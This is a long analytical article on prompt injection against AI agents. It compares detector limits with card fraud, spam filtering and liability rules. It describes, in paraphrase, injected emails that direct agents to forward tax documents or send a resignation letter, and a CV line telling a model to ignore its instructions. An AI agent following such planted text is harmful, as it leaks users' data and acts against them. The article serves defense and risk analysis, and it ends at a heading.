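# What spam filters, fraud detection and other imperfect defenses imply for prompt injection

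## Prompt injection and the argument from older defenses

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The attacker puts instructions into content that the model will process, and the model follows them instead of doing what its user or developer wants. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system, but plants the instructions in a web page, email or shared document for somebody else's model to read. The damage depends on what the model can do. An agent, meaning a language model with access to tools, can browse the web, send email, spend money and run code, and an attacker who hijacks one can do the same.

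The companies that build agents admit that some injections get through, and a common reply is that security has always worked this way. Spam filters let some spam through, fraud scoring approves some stolen cards, and virus scanners miss new viruses, yet people keep using email, cards and computers. Whether people should tolerate similar failures in agents depends on why they can tolerate the older ones, and on whether those reasons still hold when a language model fails.

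### An email that asks for tax documents

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack on ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent mode. In this mode, an agent clicks and types for the user, often in accounts where the user is already logged in. An attacker emails the user text that tells the agent to ignore the user's request and forward sensitive tax documents to the attacker. The user then asks the agent to summarize the unread emails. The agent has to read the emails to summarize them, so the model receives the attacker's text along with the user's request. If the agent follows the attacker's instructions, it sends the documents from the user's own account, and the attacker needs only the user's email address, not a password or a software bug. Security engineers call this unauthorized transfer of private data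 exfiltration.

In its own tests, OpenAI found a similar attack that worked. It trained a language model to write injections and rewarded it for the ones that succeeded. One was an email that contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email attack that external researchers reported to the company. The email looks like a routine follow-up on a restructuring, with a list of chores, but its author adds in passing that the reader's assistant has full authorization to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance" system. The attack worked in half of the test runs, all of which used the same user request for deep research on that day's emails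 about a new employee process. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda has found phishing emails that aim to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

### No separate channel for instructions

An application that summarizes email sends the model the user's request and the email as a single piece of text, as Microsoft explains in its account of how it defends against indirect prompt injection. The model processes that text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts which token is likely to come next. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. His example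 is a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model treats that line as a command even though the recruiter meant the CV as data.

Engineers have dealt with this confusion between data and commands before, and have sometimes eliminated it completely. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller could control the switch by whistling. Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, fixed this by carrying the commands on a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page. Parameterised queries pass the field's contents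 to the database strictly as values, so the database engine can never read them as commands.

Language models do not yet have an equivalent of the parameterised query, which separates instructions from data completely by construction. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines this separation for models that answer a single prompt. It also provides a dataset and a proxy measure for estimating how much separation a given model achieves, without access to the model's internals. Vendors train their models to put the user's instructions above anything they find in a document. This training helps a great deal, but it works for most texts rather than all of them, and attackers look for the texts where it fails.

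### Probabilistic and deterministic defenses

Microsoft divides its protections into probabilistic and deterministic defenses, a distinction that is useful for other systems too. A probabilistic defense makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. A deterministic defense guarantees by design that a particular attack cannot succeed, even if a language model in the system behaves unpredictably.

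Microsoft's Spotlighting and Prompt Shields are both probabilistic defenses. With Spotlighting, the application marks all outside text by putting delimiters around it, inserting a special character between its words, or encoding it. It also tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text, and the model usually complies. Prompt Shields is a classifier that Microsoft trained on known injections.

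An example of a deterministic defense is Microsoft's fix for a data leak reported by the researcher Johann Rehberger. An injection can make a model include an image in its answer, with an address that points to the attacker's server and contains the user's private data. The user's browser fetches the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker. Microsoft's fix blocks this route outright, even if the attacker has fooled the model. But the guarantee covers only this route. An agent that can write to a public code repository could still leak the same data there.

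Microsoft prefers hard guarantees where possible, but it calls deterministic detection of indirect injections an open research challenge. It therefore tries to design applications so that a successful injection does no harm. It compares this policy to exploit mitigations such as address randomization, which leave a software bug in place but make it harder to attack.

The word "probabilistic" can mislead by making misses sound like chance events. Microsoft traces the uncertainty to randomness in the system, such as in how a model picks its next token. But a classifier can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, so an attacker who finds a wording that gets past it can send that wording to a thousand inboxes. Adaptive attackers search for such wordings by probing the defense and changing the attack until it works.

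The attack success rate, the usual measure of prompt injection risk, is the share of attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. It means very little without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. With ten attempts the attacker succeeded 33.6 percent of the time, and with a hundred, 63 percent. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. The lower measured figure suggests that some targets resisted every variation while others failed against the right one.

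### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A detector can let an attack through (a miss) or block a legitimate message (a false alarm). Most detectors score each message and block everything above a threshold, so the operator can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold.

Suppose an invented filter reads 100,000 emails, of which 100 carry an injection.

| | Block above 0.5 | Block above 0.9 |
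|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 95 | 70 |
| Misses | 5 | 30 |
| False alarms | 1,998 (2% of legitimate mail) | 100 (0.1% of legitimate mail) |
| Share of alarms that are real attacks | 4.5% | 41% |

At the lower threshold, the filter catches nearly every attack, but more than 95% of its alarms are false, and users would soon stop looking at them. At the higher threshold, the alarms are worth reading, but thirty attacks reach the agent. This tradeoff arises because attacks are rare. When legitimate emails outnumber injections by 999 to 1, even a small error rate on legitimate mail produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

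Real detectors behave the same way. Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven of them in *PIDS-Bench*. The strongest scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector catches more attacks and raises fewer false alarms. Its alarms were correct 89 percent of the time when one input in ten was an attack, but only 7 percent of the time when one in 1,000 was.

Harmless pages may outnumber injected ones by even more on the web. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 telltale phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. At that rate, the same detector would raise roughly 1,600 false alarms for each real one. The count is a minimum because a search for known phrases misses injections worded differently. It also includes injections with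 different motives. Site operators had placed four fifths of them, and many of the collected texts served to protect content or expose automated visitors. Inboxes differ because attackers choose whom to write to.

Moving the threshold does not always help. Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public datasets, and their strongest detector blocked 31 percent of them. They then tried every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, but none of the three detectors they had trained themselves had a false alarm rate below about 22 percent on these prompts, on average. The detectors were almost certain that many of the harmless prompts were attacks, giving them scores far above any workable threshold. Someone who asks how to protect a system prompt from hijacking uses much the same vocabulary as a hijacker. The researchers chose the prompts to provoke such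 errors, so the 31 percent rate does not predict what would happen with ordinary traffic, but a company whose staff discuss security all day would see something similar.

Detection rates can also fall sharply when the test material differs from the training material. On familiar data, with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best detector in *PIDS-Bench* caught 98 percent of attacks. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) allowed the same false-alarm rate on a mixture of outside benchmarks, and the detectors it tested caught between 0.9 and 12.5 percent. Those detectors did not include the 98 percent model, which Shire and Kim trained themselves, so unfamiliar text may not explain the whole gap. A single detector in *PIDS-Bench* provides a cleaner comparison. It caught at least 99 percent of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial vocabulary, but 44 percent of those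 phrased in programming vocabulary. This drop occurred even though the attacker got no feedback and had no chance to adapt.

### The argument, premise by premise

Filters this leaky would seem to settle the matter against agents, except that other fields run on leaky filters too. Spelled out, the argument from precedent has four premises:

1. Several fields accept defenses that sometimes fail.
2. Their acceptance is reasonable.
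3. Certain conditions make it reasonable.
4. Prompt injection meets those conditions.

If all four hold, people may reasonably accept defenses against prompt injection that sometimes fail.

Hardly anyone disputes that other fields accept imperfect defenses. Whether they are right to do so needs separate evidence, because a field can keep a poor defense out of habit, or because the people who choose it don't bear the losses when it fails. The conditions that make an imperfect defense acceptable are also hard to identify, since email may remain usable for reasons that have little to do with its spam filters. Whether prompt injection meets those conditions will vary by product, and a defense that is acceptable for an assistant that only writes summaries may not be for one that moves money. Public versions of the argument tend to skip these steps and go straight from the fact that other fields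 accept imperfect defenses to the conclusion that such defenses are acceptable for prompt injection.

OpenAI has drawn the comparison several times. In October 2025 its security chief, Dane Stuckey, likened prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and called on everyone to learn responsible use. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who holds that 99 percent is a failing grade in application security, doubted this history in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). As he remembers it, the average user never really learned to avoid viruses, and the fight has gone much better on mobile platforms, which tightly restrict what software can do. If he is right, the precedent still applies, but it supports restricting software rather than relying on users to learn caution.

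Two months later, OpenAI made the comparison that drew the most attention, writing that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Social engineering means tricking people, rather than machines, into giving up money or information, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as a form of it. In the December text, though, OpenAI does not call any particular miss rate good enough. It promises to lower the rate through a loop in which its automated attacker finds new injections and the company trains the agent to resist them.

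The March 2026 version of the argument is the best because it requires other systems to limit the damage when manipulation succeeds. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service employee who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers lie or make threats, and the employer expects some of them to succeed, so other systems cap the refunds and flag likely phishing. OpenAI applies the idea in a check called Safe Url, which checks whether information from a conversation is about to be sent to a third party. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

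A cap on refunds is easy to adapt to an agent that spends money, but harder to adapt to the tax documents, where forwarding a single email causes the whole loss.

### The Decoder's objection

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading. Scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, and people can learn to resist them. An agent's weakness is in the language model's architecture, and only the vendor can fix it. The Decoder argues that equating the two shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that agents may fall for scams because people do.

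The contrast between trainable people and unfixable software is weaker than it looks. If Willison is right about viruses, decades of advice did not teach people much. Models do respond to training, and OpenAI can ship a retrained agent to every Atlas user at once, whereas no employer can retrain a whole workforce at once. The Decoder also supported its case with a figure that is now out of date. It wrote that targeted attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more than three times out of ten, which matches the Gray Swan result for ten attempts; the rate for a single attempt was under one in twenty. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives rates for the later Claude Opus 5 of 0.2 percent for one attempt and 2.0 percent within fifteen. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in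 any of 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own tests.

One company's progress against prompt injection does not protect other companies' models. In the comparison on Schneier's blog, attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 16.5 percent of the time against the most robust model not made by Anthropic, and 20 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When writing about Opus 4.5, Anthropic said that even a 1 percent attack success rate represents meaningful risk.

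The Decoder has the better case on responsibility. Users cannot inspect or retrain the model, yet OpenAI advises them to keep the agent logged out where they can, read confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad orders such as "review my inbox and do whatever it takes." The advice is sensible, but it makes users responsible for part of the defense when they know the least about the attack. Willison calls this an unfair burden. He adds that he would lend a trusted friend his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, whereas an agent faces none.

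### Tolerated and tolerable

*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), grew out of a public inquiry into a planned reactor, but its distinction between tolerable and acceptable risk also fits software well. To tolerate a risk is to live with it for the sake of certain benefits, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and to keep reducing it where possible. An acceptable risk is one that people will take more or less as it stands. HSE adds that experts alone should not make the final judgment, because other people have to bear the risk.

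The argument from precedent has to show that older defenses are tolerable, meaning that people have good reason to accept them, and not only that people tolerate them. People put up with bad defenses when they do not know the miss rate, when they have no alternative or when someone else bears the losses, and precedents of that sort do not support the argument.

HSE sorts risks into three categories, which apply fairly well to agents. Some risks are so great that a regulator must refuse them. Others are so small that no further precaution is necessary. For everything between, the operator must reduce the risk to the lowest level practicable, given the benefits and the cost of reducing it further. HSE also insists that risk means the chance and the consequences taken together, so an attack success rate alone can't show whether a risk is acceptable. A 2% success rate is a greater risk for an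 assistant that can mail out a tax return than for one that can only draft summaries.

### Eight conditions

The table lists eight conditions that could give people good reason to accept a nonzero miss rate, each with an older defense that illustrates it clearly. The list is original to this reference, and another reader of the same history might divide the conditions differently.

| Condition | What it requires | Older defense |
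|---|---|---|
| Reversible losses | Someone can undo the harm or repay the victim | Card-fraud scoring |
| A human step before harm | A miss does nothing until a person acts on it | Spam filtering |
| Recovery and limited spread | The victim can clean up, and one infection does not become many | Malware detection |
| Secret randomness with visible failure | The attacker must guess a hidden value, and a wrong guess shows | Address randomization, which loads programs at unpredictable places in memory |
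| Attacker cost above gain | A successful attack costs more than it earns | CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors |
| An exact fix behind the filter | The filter buys time while developers repair the flaw itself | Web application firewalls, which screen requests to a website |
| Fast learning from attacks | An attack on one user soon improves the protection of all | Spam and malware filters |
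| Comparable measurement | Testers attack rival products in the same way and report in the same unit | Biometric spoof detection, which looks for fake fingers and faces |

Reversible losses and a human step limit the harm from a missed attack, while secret randomness and attacks that are expensive to mount limit how often anyone exploits a defense's weaknesses. Comparable measurement lets buyers check a vendor's claims about how often a defense fails, though it doesn't directly make anyone safer. A field doesn't need to meet all eight conditions. For example, a bank that refunds every fraudulent charge can tolerate a filter that thieves beat fairly often, as long as the refunds don't cost more than the card business earns.

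## Card fraud and losses that can be reversed

Card issuers approve some payments by thieves every day, and people keep using their cards because they can usually get the money back. A card payment and any refund involve five parties: the cardholder, the issuer (the bank that provided the card), the merchant, the acquirer (the merchant's bank), and a network such as Visa or Mastercard, which connects the two banks and writes the rules for disputes between them.

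### From checkout to chargeback

Suppose a thief types a stolen card number into an online shop to buy headphones for €180. The shop sends the request to its acquirer, which passes it through the network to the issuer. The issuer's software scores the chance of fraud from details such as the amount, the shop, the device and the cardholder's usual spending. The issuer approves purchases with low scores and refuses those with very high scores. For scores in between, it can challenge the buyer with what European law calls strong customer authentication. This requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the buyer knows, such as a password; something the buyer has, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint.

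The issuer can calculate its threshold because the possible loss is money. If it puts the chance of fraud at 1 percent, approving the €180 purchase has an expected cost of €1.80. It can compare that amount with the cost of a challenge, which makes some honest buyers give up.

If the software misses the theft, the shop ships the headphones and receives its money. The cardholder later notices the charge and disputes it. The issuer refunds the cardholder and can reclaim the money from the acquirer, which takes it from the shop. This reversal is called a chargeback. The shop can contest it with evidence that the real cardholder made the purchase, but by then, according to the payments consultant Mekkaoui in *Chargebacks*, the issuer has already classed the payment as fraud and refunded its customer.

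Who bears the loss depends on which checks took place. In Europe, if the buyer passed strong authentication, liability for fraud moves from the shop to the card issuer. If the shop's side chose to skip the check, the shop or its acquirer generally pays. The law protects the cardholder in either case. In the EU, the bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss from a lost or stolen card, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. In the United States, a credit-card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorized charges, and the card networks' rules usually reduce that to nothing. For debit cards, the $50 limit applies only if the holder reports the loss within two business days. After that it rises to $500, and a holder who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more.

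The thief still has the headphones, but the rules move the loss from a person who could do little to prevent it to companies that handle millions of payments and can include the cost of fraud in their prices.

### Three cents per hundred euros

Payment companies in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighboring countries) must report their fraud figures to the authorities, and the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank publish the totals. Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* puts card fraud in 2024 at €1.3 billion, or about 3.3 cents per €100 spent by card. The rate has stayed between 2.6 and 3.4 cents per €100 in every half-year since the start of 2022.

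Even with fraud rates this low, cardholders do not get everything back. Customers bore 38 percent of the losses on card payments that companies recorded in 2024. Their share ranged from 12 percent in some countries to more than 87 percent in others. The EBA and ECB suggest that countries may interpret the law differently, especially what counts as an authorized payment or gross negligence. A legal right to a refund is therefore only a rough guide to who bears the loss.

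The card figure also can't be compared directly with an attack success rate. A fraud rate divides the money stolen by all the money spent, the vast majority of it in payments no thief touched, whereas an attack success rate counts only attacks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed against 0.2 percent of single attempts in the tests described earlier. That is 20 basis points, but it doesn't make the model six times worse than a card. To convert one figure into the other, a bank would need to know how often attackers target agents and how much they take each time. A card fraud rate already reflects both, because it is based on what real thieves stole after adapting to the banks' defenses.

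### Permission that depends on the fraud rate

Strong authentication slows buyers down, so European law lets a payment company with a low enough fraud rate skip it for remote payments that look low-risk. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, this exemption, called transaction risk analysis, applies only if the company's real-time analysis finds nothing abnormal, the payment does not exceed a ceiling, and the company's overall fraud rate is at or below the reference rate for that ceiling. The reference rates for remote card payments are as follows.

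| Ceiling per payment | Highest permitted fraud rate | Fraud per €100 million spent | Rate applied to one payment at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% (13 basis points) | €130,000 | 13 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% (6 basis points) | €60,000 | 15 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% (1 basis point) | €10,000 | 5 cents |

A company that handles €100 million in remote card payments over a quarter and finds €45,000 of fraud has a fraud rate of 4.5 basis points. It may skip strong authentication only for payments of up to €250. As the last column shows, the permitted rate falls steeply enough as payments get larger that the expected loss on a single payment never gets much above 15 cents. The limits follow the principle that HSE applied to nuclear risk, that chance and consequences should be considered together.

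The formula also prevents a company from using generous refunds to hide a weak filter. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, the chapter that contains the rule, counts the full value of fraudulent payments "whether the funds have been recovered or not", over a rolling period of 90 days. If the fraud rate rises above the reference rate, the company must immediately tell the authorities and explain how it will bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters above the reference rate, it loses the exemption for that range of payments. In the example, an increase in fraud from €45,000 to €70,000 would start this process for payments between €100 and €250.

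Companies used this exemption for about 29 percent of the remote card payments that went through without strong authentication in 2024. Fraud on those payments was 8 to 9 basis points, well above the average for all cards. The rule allows this because its limit applies to all of a company's remote card payments, not only the exempted ones. Still, the convenience comes with more fraud, and the EBA and ECB suspect that fraudsters deliberately target payments likely to qualify for an exemption.

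A similar rule could let an AI agent spend up to €100 without asking its user, but only while its vendor's audited losses stayed below a set rate. The rule would need records of losses in real use, which laboratory tests cannot supply.

### Liability and effort

Whoever has to refund victims of fraud has a reason to prevent it. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued this in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) by comparing how banks handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson concluded that American banks had a motive to protect their systems properly, while British banks became careless until waves of fraud forced them to act. The American banks spent less on security but suffered much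 less fraud, because they spent more effectively.

This comparison can't prove the point because the two countries differ in too many ways. Britain has since produced better evidence by changing who pays for one kind of fraud, on a known date.

In an authorized push-payment scam, a thief persuades someone to send money from their own bank account, for example by posing as a builder or a bank employee. Strong authentication does little to help, because the real customer passes every check. The transfer arrives within moments, and the thief can move the money through other accounts before the victim notices. Prompt injection works in much the same way, because the attacker never logs in and instead gets an agent with genuine access to carry out the theft.

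Bank transfers also show that a fraud rate reveals little about how victims fare. Fraud on credit transfers in the EEA was 0.001 percent of their value in 2024, about a thirtieth of the card rate, partly because the total includes large, well-protected business payments. Yet customers bore about 85 percent of the €2.2 billion in recorded losses, a larger share than with cards. Scams that manipulated the payer made up 74 percent of the fraud by value.

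Britain had a voluntary refund code for these scams until October 2024, when its Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made reimbursement mandatory. Payment firms must now refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, minus an optional deduction of up to £100. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it split the cost equally (PSR, 2026). Charging the receiving firm half was new for all firms. Before that, a bank had little financial reason to find out whether it had provided a thief with an account.

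Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, covers the first year. The average monthly value of these scams was 21 percent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. It fell most at the firms that had had the highest fraud rates. Firms reimbursed 65 percent of losses, up from 54 percent, but the total they refunded did not change because there was less fraud. They spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and reporting.

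The rule applied to the whole market at once, so the evaluators could not compare these firms with firms it did not cover. The evidence that the rule caused the reductions comes from their pattern and from what firms told the evaluators. The evaluators found that the new liability was an important reason for tighter controls, though not the only one. Some fraud may also have moved to payments outside the rule, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges.

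Banks dispute how much the policy achieved. UK Finance (2026), their trade association, reports that push-payment fraud rose 19 percent in 2025. It counts scams by the date a firm closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counted them by the date of payment. Counting by payment date better shows whether behavior changed after October 2024, but it misses investment and romance scams that victims have not yet discovered. The evidence of a fall is therefore reasonably good for scams that victims notice quickly and weak for those they discover later. UK Finance also points out that a refund does not undo the psychological harm of being deceived.

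There is little sign so far that refunds make people less careful. The PSR (2026) reports that over the first 18 months, firms returned 88 percent of the money lost in eligible claims and rejected only 3 percent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. (The 88 percent is higher than Frontier's 65 percent because it excludes scams that the rule does not cover.) But in a survey cited by Frontier Economics, only 24 percent of consumers had heard of the policy, and people who do not know about refunds have no reason to rely on them.

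The EU is moving more slowly and will cover less. A new Payment Services Regulation would require banks to refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank, but not victims of investment or romance scams. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for Parliament's vote and around the end of 2028 as the expected start of the main refund rules. The bank would have to prove any claim that the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026).

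### When an agent makes the purchase

Of the harms prompt injection can cause, a card purchase looks the easiest to reverse. If a planted instruction makes an agent order a €180 pair of headphones for a stranger, the user can dispute the charge. But the dispute process depends on establishing whether the cardholder authorized the payment, which is harder when an agent placed the order.

The user authorized the agent to use the card. The agent may be running in the user's browser, logged in to the user's accounts, so the purchase can look normal to the issuer's scoring software. Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0, which Mekkaoui describes, lets a merchant overturn a fraud dispute by showing earlier undisputed purchases with matching identifiers, such as the device or internet address. Visa designed it to catch customers who falsely deny their own purchases. An injected purchase made from the user's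 computer could produce the same match, and the victim could then lose the dispute.

The law is also unclear about who is liable when a prompt injection causes a payment. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, the new regulation will treat a transaction as unauthorized if a fraudster initiates or changes it, and the payment provider will be liable for the full amount. A thief who plants text on a web page arguably initiates the payment that follows, but a bank could reply that the user's own agent initiated it with the user's permission. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* raises a similar case, in which someone alters a purchasing agent's instructions before a payment goes out, and asks who could then show what the company had approved. Panelists at a banking conference in November 2026 discussed the same problem, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents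 Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized.

American Express, which both issues cards and runs its own network, has published the most detailed answer among these sources. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) describes its framework, Intent Intelligence, which came out in October 2026. Before the agent buys anything, the system records the user's instructions and limits, such as the merchant and maximum budget, and the user approves them. The system then creates an identifier and a token as proof of that approval. The agent exchanges the token for a payment credential that stands in for the real card number, and the system checks the purchase against what the user approved.

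If those checks run outside the model, they are a deterministic defense against some attacks. Even if an injection got the agent to try to buy from an unapproved shop or spend ten times the budget, the payment would fail. An attack that stayed within the limits would still get through. For example, a planted product review could steer an agent with a €100 budget to overpriced shoes from an approved shop, and the recorded purchase would match the user's instructions.

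The refund promise has a similar gap, because it is not clear whether American Express would treat a successful injection as an agent's error. The company announced Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026 but has not yet published its full terms. It says it will "in the future" protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, provided the agent is registered and sends proof of the user's intent. The customer must first try to return the goods where possible, and claims may fail if the intent was "subjective or non-verifiable", as when someone asks for the "best" product. Intent Intelligence had no live integrations when it came out. Visa and Mastercard are building rival tools, Intelligent Commerce and Agent Pay.

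Issuers have not settled on a policy either. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that JPMorgan Chase, the largest American credit-card issuer by purchase volume, has been blocking agents that shop with its customers' card details, while agents can use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Executives at other large banks say that agents are very hard to detect. Agents still make few purchases, so banks have little experience to help them estimate losses. Issuers could cover the losses from fees if agent purchases turn out like other card payments, but for now that forecast is based on purchases that people made themselves.

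### Harms that no bank can refund

Chargebacks cover card payments but not the other actions an agent can take. The harm from an injection depends on what the user can restore afterwards and whether anyone can limit the loss in advance.

| Harm | What can reverse it | What remains | What a limit could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | Return, refund or chargeback | The effort of a dispute, and a loss for the merchant or bank | Money per purchase and per day |
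| Bank transfer | A recall, if the money is still there, or a refund scheme | Often the whole amount | Money, or a list of approved recipients |
| Sent email | Usually only a correction | Whatever the recipient learned or did | Messages, or a list of approved recipients |
| Deleted file | A backup or a recycle bin | Work done since the last copy | Deletions, or days before permanent erasure |
| Leaked password or card number | A replacement | Anything the thief did before the change | Accounts that the password opens |
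| Leaked tax return or medical record | Nothing | The full loss of privacy | Nothing useful for a single document |

The resignation letter that OpenAI's automated attacker produced falls between these cases. A chief executive will probably ignore the letter if an explanation arrives five minutes later, but the explanation comes too late if the executive has already told the board. Deleting a file does almost no harm when a company keeps good backups, unless the same agent can delete those too.

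Leaks differ most from card fraud. A stolen card number is also leaked data, but the bank can cancel it and issue another, which makes the thief's copy worthless. A medical history can't be replaced, and although money can compensate the victim, and a court may award some, no one can take the information back from everyone who has read it.

Losses from leaks also add up differently from fraud losses. Ten fraudulent purchases lose the bank roughly ten times as much as one, so preventing nine of them saves most of the money. But an attacker who wants a particular tax return needs to succeed only once, so a filter that cuts ten leaks of that document to one has not reduced the victim's loss. Lowering the success rate still helps if fewer people suffer a leak at all, but an average across users, like a fraud rate in basis points, doesn't show how bad a leak is for the person affected.

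### What a cap can limit

OpenAI's comparison of an agent to a support worker with capped refunds supports limiting losses before they happen. OpenAI argues that screening every message for attacks is not enough, because recognizing a well-written attack is as difficult as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context. It recommends asking, for any AI agent, what controls a human in the same job would need, and building those.

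Suppose a shop's agent can give refunds of up to €50 each, and the payment software limits the agent's refunds to a total of €1,000 a day. On a day with 1,000 dishonest requests and a 2 percent success rate, 20 succeed and the shop loses €1,000. If attackers find a wording that works every time, the first 20 requests use up the allowance and the shop still loses €1,000. Without the daily limit, it would lose €50,000. The limit lets the shop calculate its maximum daily loss without knowing the attack success rate, but honest customers who ask after the allowance is used up must wait for a human.

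A refund limit works because software outside the model can count refunds and the shop that sets the limit also pays for the losses. The second condition often fails for an agent working for a consumer, because its vendor may set the default spending limit while the user or the bank bears the loss. In Anderson's account, British banks became careless because they likewise did not bear the losses.

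To protect data, OpenAI relies on controlling where information can go. It says an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party). Its Safe Url check guards that kind of sink. If the check misses a transfer, or the user approves one without reading it, everything in that message has leaked and can't be taken back. Limiting message size would help little, because a password or a diagnosis fits in a few words.

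A company that holds records on many people can still limit how much data an injection exposes. If the database gives a support agent only the file of the customer it is serving, a successful injection exposes one person's data instead of a million people's. A hospital could limit an agent to ten patient records an hour and require an employee to approve any more. These limits keep the breach small for the hospital, but each patient whose record is exposed still loses the privacy of the whole record.

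## Spam filtering and the human step before harm

A leaked medical record can't be made private again the way a fraudulent charge can be refunded, so a defense against leaks has to work before the data gets out. Spam filters miss harmful messages every day, but the harm can still be prevented because a message in an inbox usually does nothing until its recipient clicks a link, opens a file or types a password.

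### How a mail filter decides

A mail provider first uses three standards to check where a message came from. Under SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature that the receiving server can verify. DMARC lets the domain's owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails these checks. A message that passes came from the domain it claims, but a spammer can also pass by registering a new domain.

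The provider therefore also considers the sender's reputation. Shared blacklists record the internet addresses of machines that have sent spam. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues compared one such list with the activity of Storm, a network of hijacked computers (a botnet) that sent spam. Of 40,864 Storm machines that reported on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on the list at some point, and most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any orders. Companies that send bulk mail also have reputations. According to Leave Me Alone, an unsubscribe service, Google advises them to keep spam complaints below 0.1 percent.

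An attacker who hijacks an assistant that can send mail can use it to send phishing links to the user's colleagues. Microsoft points out that these emails would pass the standard spoofing checks because they come from the user's real account.

After the sender checks, a classifier scores the message itself. An early and simple type, naive Bayes, compares how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, so the odds start at 1 to 1, and the filter has learned these invented frequencies:

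| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Effect on the odds of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 4% | 0.1% | × 40 |
| discount | 10% | 2% | × 5 |
| meeting | 1% | 10% | × 0.1 |

The odds that a message with "pills" and "discount" is spam are 200 to 1, or a 99.5 percent chance. If the sender adds "meeting", the odds fall to 20 to 1, or about 95 percent. A filter that blocks everything above 99 percent would stop the first message and deliver the second, which is why spammers pad their mail with ordinary words. The calculation is called "naive" because it multiplies the ratios as if words occurred independently.

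A threshold of 90 percent would stop both, along with more legitimate mail. Most people would rather delete an advertisement than lose a job offer, so providers set the threshold high. Instead of blocking a doubtful message, they can also send it to a junk folder, where the user can still find it, or hold it for a closer look. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* reports that Gmail delayed fewer than 0.05 percent of messages for this purpose. Today's filters use far more complex models than naive Bayes, but they still need a threshold.

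### What 99.9 percent leaves out

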